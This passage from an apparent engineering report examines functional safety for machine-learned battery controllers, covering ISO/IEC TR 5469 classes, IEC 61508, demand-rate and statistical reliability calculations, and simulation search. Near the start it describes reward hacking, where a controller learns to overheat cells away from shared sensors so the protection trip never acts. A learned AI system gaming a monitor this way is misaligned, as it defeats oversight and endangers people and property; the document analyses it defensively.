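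A learned controller can also undermine protection that depends on a shared sensor, even when the sensor works perfectly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text describes reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well that violates the assumptions behind its task. In its example, a camera system rewarded for detecting people follows them around and misses events elsewhere. A battery controller penalised for high *measured* temperatures might learn a charging pattern that heats the cells furthest from the sensors. If the protection system has sensors in the same positions, the controller has in effect learned to avoid the trip while overheating the battery. Separate sensors in different places, whose readings never reach the controller or its training data, would make this less likely.

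In battery plants, the controller and the safety function often share more than sensors. The battery management system may both supply the controller's temperature readings and perform the trip, and the supplier may update both the controller and the battery management system over the same remote connection. A one-way data link stops the controller from changing a trip threshold, but an engineer who misunderstands the cells can still put the same mistake into both products. According to IEC, the third edition of Part 2, which covers hardware, adds requirements on common cause failures.

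Operators can form another layer of protection. An alarm at 55 °C might allow an operator to reduce the power before the trip acts. HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly on one demand in ten, or at best one in a hundred if the alarms, instructions and training are designed exceptionally carefully. An alarm need not be safety-related if its claimed failure probability is one in ten or higher. At one in ten, it could reduce demands on the trip from 0.5 to 0.05 a year, provided that one person can respond to 500 batteries on a hot afternoon. Human supervision can also add risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text gives the example of a driver who does not know that there is black ice on the road and takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious.

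### Technology classes and usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The technical report classifies AI along two axes. One is the technology class, which reflects how far engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. Those standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not fully sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For Class III, developers cannot identify such requirements and methods.

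The class applies to each element of a system separately. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, the C++ libraries beneath a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. Parameters set by hand usually belong in class I, and so do some learned parameters that engineers can analyse and verify afterwards. The adaptive controller's resistance estimate could qualify because it is a single number with a known range. Whether a frozen network is class II or III depends on whether the additional methods work, so a supplier needs evidence about those methods, not just a description of the algorithm, to establish the class.

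The usage level records the role of the AI. The battery examples in the table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Battery example | Learning in the report's example scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to open the contactors | Offline only |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, where it cannot make decisions automatically | A network flags a doubtful temperature sensor | Offline only |
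| B1 | In development only, where the resulting function can make decisions automatically | A tool generates the trip logic | Offline only |
| B2 | In development only, where the resulting function cannot make decisions automatically | A tool helps to design a sensor diagnostic | Offline only |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A charging controller changes how often the trip must act | Offline only |
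| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network prepares the monthly revenue forecast | Online learning possible |

The two axes together determine what a developer must do. For class I, the developer follows existing standards at every level. Class II at levels A1 to C needs an additional set of requirements suited to the application. For class III at those levels, according to the report, no adequate set of methods was known at the time of publication. At level D, the class makes no difference, because conventional risk reduction must handle whatever the AI does.

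An online-learning energy controller fits neither of the last two levels well. The report's example for level C is an AI technique that increases or decreases the demand rate on a safety system, which a battery controller does whenever it decides how hard to charge on a hot day. But level C permits only offline learning. To continue learning in service, the controller would have to qualify for level D, where segregation and control of its behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function.

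Software segregation alone cannot achieve this. The report's examples for level D are a sandbox and a hypervisor, which keep one program from interfering with another on the same computer. They would stop a faulty controller from overwriting the trip threshold, but the controller would still heat the cells and so affect the protection system through the battery.

The plant's designer could remove this physical path for some hazards. If the cells stay below 60 °C even at a continuous 500 kW with the cooling at its weakest, no sequence of commands within the inverter's rating can cause a temperature demand. The designer would need a separate argument for overcharging, since continuous charging at almost any power eventually fills a battery. A level D claim is therefore easier to defend for one hazard at a time than for the controller as a whole.

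The report leaves the question partly open. It calls the classification an example, and a later clause is milder about systems that change their own behaviour. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' text, that clause warns that such systems can depart from their initial specification and are difficult to validate, and it advises very careful consideration before using them at levels A to C. A supplier could cite this clause to support online learning at level C, but would still have to explain why the restriction in the example scheme should not apply.

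### What a higher demand rate does to the risk

The battery fleet, whose protection has an average PFD of 0.005, shows how a change to the controller can raise the risk at level C. At 0.1 demands a year, each unit has 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 hazardous events a year, or one in 2,000 years. Suppose the supplier retrains the controller for a new tariff, and the new version drives each battery to its temperature limit once every two years. The rate becomes 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 a year, or one in 400 years, which is five times as high even though the protection system has not changed.

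If the operator tolerates 0.001 hazardous events a year per unit, the original demand rate allowed a PFD of up to 0.01, and 0.005 was well below that. The new demand rate allows only 0.002. Both 0.005 and 0.002 are in the SIL 2 band, so a certificate that lists only "SIL 2" would not show the shortfall. The operator could correct it by testing about every five months instead of every year, because the average PFD is proportional to the test interval *T*.

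At four demands a year, the simple product gives 0.02 hazardous events a year. That is twice the protection's dangerous failure rate λ of 0.01 a year, which the hazardous event rate cannot exceed when demands are frequent.

A fuller calculation follows a single failure. Suppose the protection fails when a time *s* remains before the next test. A hazardous event occurs only if a demand arrives within that time. If demands arrive at random at a rate *D*, the probability of this is 1 − e^(−*Ds*). Failures are equally likely at any point in the interval, so averaging over all values of *s* from 0 to *T* gives

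hazardous events per year = λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−*DT*)) / (*DT*)]

The formula assumes that the first demand after a failure exposes it and that technicians then repair the system promptly. When demands are rare, the term in square brackets is close to *DT*/2, and the formula reduces to the demand rate times the PFD. When demands are frequent, the term approaches 1 and the result approaches λ.

| Demands per unit per year | Simple product | Fuller formula | Events per year in 500 units, fuller formula |
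|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00048 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0021 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0075 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.0092 | 4.6 |

Because the hazardous-event rate cannot exceed λ, an operator can meet the target even when nobody can predict the controller's demand rate. If the operator buys protection with a dangerous failure rate of 0.001 a year (about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is SIL 2 in the hourly column), the hazardous-event rate stays within the target even if the controller drives the battery to its limit every day. This protection costs more, but it replaces a doubtful estimate of the network's behaviour with an estimate of hardware reliability, which engineers know how to make.

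The ceiling holds only if demands do not change λ. Contactors wear when they interrupt a heavy current, so a controller that causes frequent trips may make the protection less reliable. The formula also covers only hazards that the protection system detects.

Demands may also arrive together across a fleet. All 500 controllers run the same software, and a price spike during a heatwave could drive every battery to its limit on the same afternoon. The units with failed protection, 2.5 on average, would all overheat that day. The yearly average would be the same if the demands were spread out, but a fire service that can handle one burning container may not be able to handle three at once.

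Online learning can also change the demand rate, because a controller that learns by trial and error has to try commands whose results it cannot yet predict. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text warns that random exploration is particularly dangerous when a system controls process parameters and remains connected to a dangerous process. Engineers can train a controller on a simulated battery, where overheating harms nobody, and freeze it before use, but an online learner explores on the real battery.

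A fleet operator who counts trips would notice the change within a month. At 0.1 demands per unit per year, 500 batteries trip about once a week, and at 0.5 they trip about five times a week. The owner of a single battery would see about one trip every two years instead of one every ten, and would need many years to be confident that anything had changed.

### Ladkin's objection about feedback control

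TR 5469 contains only guidance, but Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that courts and other organisations may take such a document as evidence of good practice. He argues that the report's description of an AI system does not fit adaptive feedback control. If he is right, the guidance has a gap that includes energy management controllers.

Ladkin quotes the report, which divides AI into a model, which holds knowledge, and an algorithm, which draws information from the model and other inputs, for example to make a prediction. He compares the model to an oracle that the algorithm queries. A theorem prover can work this way, with a general reasoning engine calling a specialised procedure for arithmetic.

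Ladkin's counterexample is NASA's research on flight control, in which neural networks helped fly an airliner using engine thrust alone and later a modified F-15 fighter. In such a system, sensors report the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, a model combines the readings, and the adaptive controller sends commands to the actuators. The sensors then report the aircraft's new state. The controller never queries the model and receives no other inputs. It produces commands instead of predictions, which Ladkin considers an irreconcilable difference. He also objects to a passage that likens the algorithm to a software library with little knowledge of the application and no safety role. An adaptive controller contains the AI itself, and a wrong command from it may cause harm.

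The published wording weakens much of this argument. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition separates a model from its parameters. The parameters typically hold the knowledge, and the model uses them to compute a result from the inputs. A neural controller fits this description well, with its weights as the parameters and its network structure as the model. The comparison with a software library now applies to a model without its parameters, and the sentence denying the algorithm a safety role is gone. According to the published text, safety depends on both parts, and parameters too complex to analyse are a major challenge. Ladkin cites the 2024 report but was probably working from an earlier version, because he calls it a draft at one point and says that it does not define "model", although the published edition does.

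His point about predictions was weak even against the wording he quotes. The passage gives a prediction only as an example, as he acknowledges, and does not rule out a command as the output.

The objection about feedback still holds. The report describes AI in three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data, and processing inputs into outputs. A note in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text states that the diagram of these stages omits feedback loops, which matter for AI that is tightly bound into decision loops or that changes the real-world situation. An energy management controller fits both descriptions. If it charges at 400 kW, the cells warm up, so its own command partly determines the next temperature reading. A test that replays last summer's recorded temperatures misses this effect, because the recording stays the same whatever the controller commands. The tester needs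 a simulated or real battery that responds to those commands.

Online learning adds a second feedback loop, since the controller's commands also determine the data it learns from. Ladkin mentions other researchers' findings that some networks make different decisions when trained on the same data in a different order. Two batteries in the fleet could therefore end up with different controllers after operating under the same daily conditions in a different order.

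Ladkin says an adaptive controller should be accurate on every input in its operational envelope. This is stricter than his requirement for systems that consult an oracle, where he asks for accuracy only on the queries that can contribute to a hazard. He also concludes that any safety function to reduce the risk must sit between the controller and the actuators. In the battery plant, the short program that caps the power belongs there.

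### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition brings the technology classes into IEC 61508 itself. The draft of Part 4, on which national committees voted until 9 May 2025, added definitions of "software technology classes", with "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks beside the term. According to IEC, it also defined low-demand, high-demand and continuous mode separately.

BSI, the British standards body, reproduces the draft scope of Part 1 on its consultation page, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The standard would apply to class I algorithms directly, and to class II algorithms in combination with additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. The scope does not extend the standard to class III algorithms. According to a note, SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, so a supplier might truthfully advertise a SIL 2 computer while the class III network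 running on it has no SIL.

This would be clearer for a supplier who wants to claim a SIL for a frozen network than the 2010 edition, where the argument depends on two rows about fault handling. The supplier would have to show that the network is class II and then satisfy TS 22440. The draft cites TR 5469 with its year of publication but gives no year for TS 22440, which suggests that TS 22440 was unfinished when the draft was written. Suppliers have no complete set of requirements for class II until it is available.

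The IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, according to its project record. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still listed Parts 1, 2, 3 and 5 as in development after that. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the edition. It also gives early 2026 as the expected date for the committee draft for vote, a year after the IEC circulated it, so its forecast may be out of date.

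Judging by IEC's summary, the final text covers AI in less depth than some suppliers may hope. It clarifies the scope regarding AI, human factors and security, and limits the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and to references to external guidance. This is consistent with the draft, which left the detailed requirements for class II to another document, but it is unclear from the summary whether the 2025 wording on class II was kept.

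The changes to the software part are more concrete. IEC (2026) lists new requirements on regression testing, which would affect a supplier who retrains a controller every quarter, and even more so one whose controllers update themselves every night. It also lists a separate annex of guidance on "data driven systems". This annex may not be about machine learning, because the 2010 edition uses the phrase for software that engineers adapt to a site with configuration data. According to IEC, Part 5, which contains the methods for determining SILs, has only updated references and alignment with the other parts, so the new edition is unlikely to add a special method for calculating the risk from a learned controller.

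### Electricity supply under the EU AI Act

The choice of route also matters under the European Union's AI Act, although the Act draws the line differently. As adopted in 2024, it classifies AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity as high-risk. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A learned controller that enforces the 50 °C rule in a grid battery fits the first part of this definition. There is a good argument that a controller that only trades energy behind independent protection falls outside it, because the Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are not necessary for it to function. The second part of the definition leaves some doubt, since a bad enough controller can endanger property by placing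 too many demands on the protection. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

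## Statistical testing: how much failure-free operation proves

Engineers need evidence for how often a learned controller fails dangerously, whether it is inside or outside the safety function. The most direct evidence comes from running the controller on a real or simulated plant and counting its failures. A reasonably good controller will often have none, so they must estimate the failure rate from a record without failures.

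### The bound after a clean record

Suppose the controller fails each test with the same probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A larger *p* makes a clean record less likely. The 95 per cent confidence bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean record has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

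*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 300 clean tests, for example, the bound is 0.01. For continuous operation at a constant failure rate *r*, the chance of *T* clean hours is e^(−*rT*), and the same steps give an upper bound on *r* of 3/*T*. The 3 depends on the chosen confidence. It rises to 4.6 at 99 per cent and falls to 1.2 at 70 per cent, the level that the automotive standard ISO 26262 uses according to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*.

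The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one test campaign in twenty would finish without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) makes the stronger claim that the software has a better than 19-in-20 chance of meeting its target. That reading is approximately right for an assessor who considered every value of *p* equally likely before the tests. An assessor who had good reason to expect an unreliable controller should be less convinced by the same record.

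The method also works with a few failures. One failure raises the factor from 3 to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. Analog Devices, a chip maker, notes that some people reject this for systematic failures and want the fault fixed instead. The fix creates a new version, so the count restarts from zero.

### Hours and demands needed for each SIL

Annex D of IEC 61508-7, which is guidance and not a requirement, applies this mathematics to existing software with a record of use. The table compares the annex's figures in the IEC (2000) edition with those from the plain formula, which divides 3 by the upper limit of each SIL band. All are for 95 per cent confidence and no failures. The last column shows how long the invented fleet of 500 batteries would take to accumulate the required hours at 12,000 unit-hours a day.

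| SIL | Demands: plain formula | Demands: Annex D | Hours: plain formula | Hours: Annex D | Time for 500 units: plain formula / Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 25 days / 250 days |
| 2 | 300 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 250 days / 6.8 years |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 6.8 years / 68 years |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 68 years / 685 years |

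Annex D is ten times as strict because it uses the lower edge of each band. For SIL 2 in continuous mode, it requires enough hours to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ an hour, not 10⁻⁶. The annex does not explain this choice. Analog Devices suggests that software should use only a tenth of the permitted failure rate because it is one part of a safety function. This is sensible, since sensors and contactors fail too.

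Figures taken from secondary literature should be checked to see which set they belong to. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) presents the smaller figures as the content of Annex D. Analog Devices, working from the 2010 edition, gives 30 million hours for SIL 2, the same as the 2000 text.

### The battery fleet with different update intervals

If the operator counts every breach of the 50 °C rule as a failure and none occurs, the bound depends on how long each version stays in service.

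| Update interval | Hours per version | 95% bound per hour | SIL band, plain formula | SIL, Annex D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly, each unit separately | 24 | 0.12 | None | None |
| Weekly, whole fleet | 84,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | None | None |
| Quarterly, whole fleet | 1.1 million | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | None |
| Yearly, whole fleet | 4.38 million | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |

If the controller is updated weekly, even a failure-free record cannot support SIL 1. A controller that runs unchanged for a year without failure reaches the SIL 2 band by the plain formula but only SIL 1 by Annex D. At 99 per cent confidence it would narrowly miss SIL 1 under Annex D, which then requires 4.6 million failure-free hours.

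The fleet also has to run for 25 days before the record supports even the plain SIL 1 figure, and until then the operator is relying on other evidence.

The weekly record is more useful on the control-system route, which concerns how often the controller causes a demand on the protection system. If the fleet records one trip in a week, the bound is 4.7/84,000, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is about one demand every two years per unit. If the operator chose the protection assuming one demand a year, a week of data is enough to support that assumption.

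Simulation can supply the hours before release. The supplier's test suite of 10,000 simulated days contains 240,000 hours and gives a bound of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, just short of SIL 1. At ten seconds of computing per simulated day, 100 computers could produce the 3 × 10⁸ hours for SIL 4 in about two weeks. The main difficulty is then showing that the simulated days resemble real ones.

### Tests that match the operational profile

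The formulas in Annex D assume that situations occur in the tests with the same distribution as in service. IEC requires only a similar operational profile for combining records from several sites. Ladkin and Littlewood consider "similar" too weak. In their example, one combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its critical function. The developer's records exclude this mode. If a customer's plant occasionally produces that combination, the program will fail there, even though the plant's profile differs from the developer's at only one point.

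A hotter site may be enough to invalidate the bound for a battery controller. Suppose each unit in the fleet has a cell at 50 °C or above for 20 hours a year, and the controller can break the rule only during those hours. A year without failures then gives 10,000 relevant hours across the fleet and a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hot hour. At a site with 200 hot hours a year, the same controller could fail at up to 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ an hour averaged over the year. That is ten times the original bound and in the SIL 1 band, even if the failure rate per hot hour has not risen.

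The profile can also change with the controller. A version that charges harder will operate with hot cells more often than its predecessor did, so a test set built from the predecessor's logs would contain too few hours with hot cells.

Some influences may be missing from the logs. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A battery controller could depend in the same way on a network clock or a forecasting service that never failed during the recorded period.

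Sources also disagree about what distribution the tests should follow. According to exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels Achieved*, the sample sizes in Annex D require uniformly distributed inputs. Ladkin replies that they hold for any distribution. IEC's text supports him, because the prerequisites for the 3/*n* formula require test inputs to follow the distribution met in operation. The annex specifies uniform inputs for another method, which checks how accurately a program handles thresholds. That method needs 10,000 tests for two variables at an accuracy of 1 per cent, and by the same reasoning 10¹⁰ for five.

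Uniform tests could mislead the operator of a battery. Suppose a controller fails only when prices are very high and the battery is hot and nearly empty. If this combination occurs on one simulated day in a million but one service day in a thousand, 10,000 simulated days will probably show no failures. The bound would then be 3 × 10⁻⁴ failures a day, below the true rate of 10⁻³.

### Independent trials

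Adding up the hours of 500 units assumes that each unit provides separate evidence. But the units run the same software, follow the same electricity market and may be exposed to the same weather. If the danger lies in heatwaves that coincide with price spikes, and six of these occurred during the year, there were only six relevant trials. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few trials, but the exact equation gives a bound of 0.39, so the operator could not rule out a controller that fails in more than a third of such events.

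A dangerous controller can therefore run for a long time without failing. Suppose one summer in five brings a heatwave in which every controller breaks the 50 °C rule once a day for ten days. The long-run average is two failures per unit per year, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ an hour. But four years in five have no failures, and after any one of them the formula gives 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is more than 300 times too low. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic for this kind of reason.

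Hours within one unit are not independent either, because the battery's charge and temperature carry over from one hour to the next. Some nuclear protection software avoids this problem by returning to a fixed starting state after each use. Ladkin and Littlewood extend this to software that resets periodically by treating everything between two resets as one trial. A battery controller that cleared its memory every midnight would give 182,500 trials a year across the fleet, and a bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a day. This equals 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, so grouping the hours into days does not weaken the bound. However, the battery does not reset at midnight, so its charge and temperature at that moment must count among the inputs.

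Ladkin and Littlewood make a stronger objection about operating systems, which IEC names as particularly suitable for Annex D. Each run from start-up to shut-down has a sequence of inputs that will almost certainly never recur, and they conclude that the figures would be valid only if exactly the recorded sequences occurred again. But the derivation of 3/*n* requires only that past and future sequences are random draws from the same distribution, so no sequence has to appear twice. If exact repetition were required, no battery record would count, since no summer repeats minute by minute. Their practical worry is harder to answer, because the operator has to show that next year's prices and weather will come from the same distribution as last year's.

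### Recognising failures

An operating record can show no failures because nobody noticed them. In a battery plant, the battery management system may block an excessive command, so a log of delivered power would show nothing wrong. The operator therefore has to log the controller's commands as well. Even then, a temperature sensor that reads low would hide a breach of the temperature limit. Analog Devices lists common weaknesses in field data, including unreported minor failures, transient glitches that nobody can reproduce, and shipped units whose time in storage the supplier counts as operation.

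Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection. A weaker claim is still possible if the operator knows that the logs record at least a fraction *d* of failures, each independently of the others. Recorded failures then occur at a rate of at least *d* · *r*, and the bound on *r* becomes 3/(*dT*). If the logs record half the failures, a year with none recorded gives a bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is outside the SIL 2 band. The logs must record about 69 per cent of failures to keep the bound inside the band. That is plausible for the 50 °C rule, because a computer can check every logged command against it, but much less plausible for a vague requirement such as "avoid unnecessary stress on the cells".

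### Unchanged software

IEC 61508 lets a supplier combine operating experience only if the software version in the new system is identical to the version that produced the record. Both the modification procedure and Annex D would treat each retrained network as a new version. Freezing the weights is not quite enough, because the network may still respond differently to the same hot cell if the supplier updates the software that prepares its temperature readings.

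The adaptive controller with its resistance estimate *R* is a borderline case. Its program stays the same, so an assessor might count all its operating hours towards a single version. But the calculation also assumes a constant chance of failure, which may change as the battery ages and *R* rises. An operating record from batteries at 20 milliohms is weak evidence of how the same program will perform at 35 milliohms.

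### The limits at very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 established the limits of statistical evidence. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software whose failure could kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls. The usual target for such functions is about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures an hour. Demonstrating this rate by the plain formula takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot feasibly quantify reliability at this level.

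Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways round the problem. One is a reliability growth model, which uses the failures found and repaired during testing to predict how reliable the software will become. They found that such models still require excessive testing. The other is to run several separately programmed versions and compare their outputs. If three versions each failed with a probability of 10⁻³ in a given hour, and did so independently, the probability of all three failing in that hour would be only 10⁻⁹. But Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates. Checking that joint failures are this rare would again take billions of hours of observation.

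In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) looked at a wider range of evidence, including models of a system's structure and informal arguments from good engineering practice. They argue that combining several kinds of evidence raises the reliability that people can validate, but not enough to reach such extreme targets for complex software.

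A period without failure is weak evidence that a much longer period will also be free of failures. If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely and then observes *T* hours without failure, the probability of a further *S* hours without failure is *T*/(*T* + *S*). After a year without failure, the battery fleet therefore has only an even chance of another.

These limits are less severe for an energy controller, because SIL 1 and SIL 2 allow dangerous failure rates two to four orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁹ per hour. The 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1 would take a single battery 34 years, but a fleet can collect them in weeks or months.

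### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/*T* bound is based only on the failure-free record. Bayesian inference can include the assessor's other evidence. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution of how likely each failure rate seems before the tests, and then updates it with the results. But nobody can justify a complete distribution for a new controller, and the prior's shape may strongly affect the answer.

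Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to make only one or two statements that the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶ an hour". The result is then calculated from the least favourable of all the priors that agree with these statements. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) laid some of the groundwork by including an expert's doubt about a claim in the calculation.

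For the fleet, the worst case is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the failure rate is at most *a*, and let *b* be the higher rate that the supplier wants to claim. The least favourable prior puts all the confidence θ exactly at *a*, where a clean record is least likely among the good rates. It puts all the doubt just above *b*, where a clean record is most likely among the bad ones. After *T* clean hours, the confidence that the rate is at most *b* is then

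θe^(−*aT*) / [θe^(−*aT*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*bT*)]

The table below takes *a* as 10⁻⁶ and *b* as 10⁻⁵, the limit for SIL 1. One week of fleet operation is 84,000 hours.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶ | Confidence in SIL 1 after one clean week | Clean fleet days needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 40 |
| 50% | 68% | 27 |
| 80% | 89% | 14 |
| 90% | 95% | 7 |

The plain formula gives 25 days of failure-free operation, whatever the assessor believed beforehand. Strong prior evidence reduces this to a week, which would make weekly updates compatible with the plain SIL 1 limit. But the assessor must already be 90 per cent confident at the start, and the failure-free week only raises this to 95 per cent. A sceptical assessor has to wait longer than 25 days.

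The gain therefore depends on the evidence for the 90 per cent. For conventional software, an assessor might base the figure on the development work that Part 3 prescribes, but less of that work applies to a trained network. Simulation results could contribute, provided that the assessor does not count the same tests again in the failure-free record.

Prior confidence that the software contains no dangerous fault has a larger effect. If an assessor gives this a probability of one half and then sees a clean year, the chance of a second clean year is at least 83 per cent, even under the least favourable prior. Without such confidence it was 50 per cent. An assessor might reasonably have this confidence in the short conventional program that caps the power, after reading and testing every line, but it would be hard to defend for a network with 10,000 weights. *Conservative Software Reliability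 Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities of future failure-free operation, mainly for use with safety-critical software. It models failures as independent trials with a fixed probability, so a fleet under shared weather would not fit the model without further work.

Salako and Zhao relax that assumption. They let the assessor specify how much doubt there is that the tests are independent, and derive conservative bounds that account for it. Their worked example is a nuclear plant's protection system. For the battery fleet, the doubt would be substantial, which would reduce the benefit of pooling 500 units.

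### Carrying evidence to the next version

A supplier who updates the controller every week would like to reuse the previous version's record. Annex D doesn't allow the two versions' hours to be added together, but conservative Bayesian inference can use the old record as prior evidence about the new version. This requires an improvement argument, a reasoned case that the new version is at least as reliable as the old one. Researchers have already applied the method to tasks that learned components often perform. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) mentions earlier research on improvement arguments for autonomous vehicles and a conservative bound on the reliability of a binary classifier. Such a classifier sorts inputs into two groups, as a neural network might do when it flags faulty temperature sensors.

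Suppose the battery controller has run for a year without failure, and the operator takes this as 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁶. The supplier then retrains it, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident that the new version is no worse. In the worst case, the two 5 per cent doubts add up, leaving 90 per cent confidence that the new version's failure rate is below 10⁻⁶. According to the table above, one week without failure then gives 95 per cent confidence in SIL 1.

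The benefit shrinks with each further update. A week without failures is too short to strengthen the claim about 10⁻⁶, so each update adds another 5 per cent of doubt. After a failure-free week of its own, the second update reaches 92 per cent confidence in SIL 1, and the third reaches 89 per cent. The supplier would occasionally have to freeze a version for longer to rebuild the evidence.

The weak point is the 95 per cent confidence in each update. The assessor could look for side effects of retraining by comparing the old and new versions on the same simulated days, but a comparison over 10,000 days will probably miss a new fault that appears on one day in 100,000. Even a small update may be unsafe.

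### The dispute over statistical evidence

Ladkin argues that statistical evidence can apply to software even though software failures are systematic. Some engineers reject such evidence on principle, arguing that probability applies only to random failures and software has none. Ladkin compares the program's possible runs to balls in an urn, each representing a run with particular inputs. A ball is white if the program gives the right output for those inputs and black if it does not. No ball ever changes colour, so the failures are systematic. Chance enters because the plant, in effect, draws the balls, and the failure probability is the share of black ones. Ladkin adds that assessors have successfully used this approach on protection software in British nuclear power plants.

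This answers the objection of principle. The urn model fits a frozen neural network as well as it fits any other deterministic program. With online learning, the balls change colour between draws, because each update to the controller can change which inputs cause it to fail.

The practical objections are stronger. Ladkin and Littlewood, who defend the mathematics, report that many developers simply look up their operating hours in the table and read off a SIL. They say this generally does not work, because the conditions behind the table do not hold. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the aviation standard DO-178C, which offers no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because the available methods did not deserve confidence. That passage concerns predictions from measures such as the rate at which developers find defects, so it is not an objection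 to relying on failure-free operation.

Ladkin and Littlewood nevertheless think developers should routinely demonstrate that software meets the numerical target for its SIL, but they know of very few cases where anyone has done so adequately. The IEC does not oppose the idea, and Annex D even suggests that software built to SIL 1 could be shown to achieve SIL 2 after enough successful use in many applications. For the battery fleet, this would take 6.8 years without any changes.

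According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing generally and highly recommends it for validation at SIL 4, where Annex D specifies 300,000 demands or three billion hours. The stronger rating at SIL 4 is odd, because testing is far more practical at SIL 1.

The dispute is unsettled for learned controllers. Ladkin wrote in 2024 that statistical techniques could in theory be used to evaluate them but remained controversial for safety-related software. The case for statistics is stronger for a network than for ordinary code, because reviews and coding standards reveal so little about a network. That opacity also weakens the case, since Ladkin and Littlewood say that a clean record is rarely sufficient without knowledge of the software's internal design. An operator with a frozen controller and complete command logs could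 reasonably use the record to support an assumed demand rate on the protection system. A SIL 2 claim for the 50 °C rule would be much harder to defend on that record alone, because it would depend on one year's weather and prices being typical of all later years.

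## Simulation search for dangerous behaviour

A controller may overheat its battery so rarely that thousands of simulated days drawn from the operational profile include no day on which it happens. Falsification is an automated search for such days. A program measures how close each simulated day came to breaking a requirement and uses the result to choose the next day to simulate.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes falsification, which looks for any failure, from finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. All three tasks require only running the controller in a simulator, so they also suit a controller whose supplier keeps its weights secret.

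### From a requirement to a score

Suppose the hottest cell must stay below 60 °C, the temperature at which the protection system trips, through any day of prices, load and weather. Engineers usually write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured values over time:

□[0, 24 h] (*T* < 60)

The box means "always", and the brackets give the period. Other operators express "eventually" and "until".

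Such a formula also gives each run a score, called robustness, for the margin by which it met or missed the requirement. Here, robustness is the smallest value of 60 − *T* during the day. If the hottest cell peaks at 52 °C, the robustness is 8. A negative value means the run violated the requirement.

Requirements with several parts are harder to score. The rule that power must not exceed 100 kW while a cell is at 50 °C or above becomes

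□[0, 24 h] (*T* ≥ 50 → |*P*| ≤ 100)

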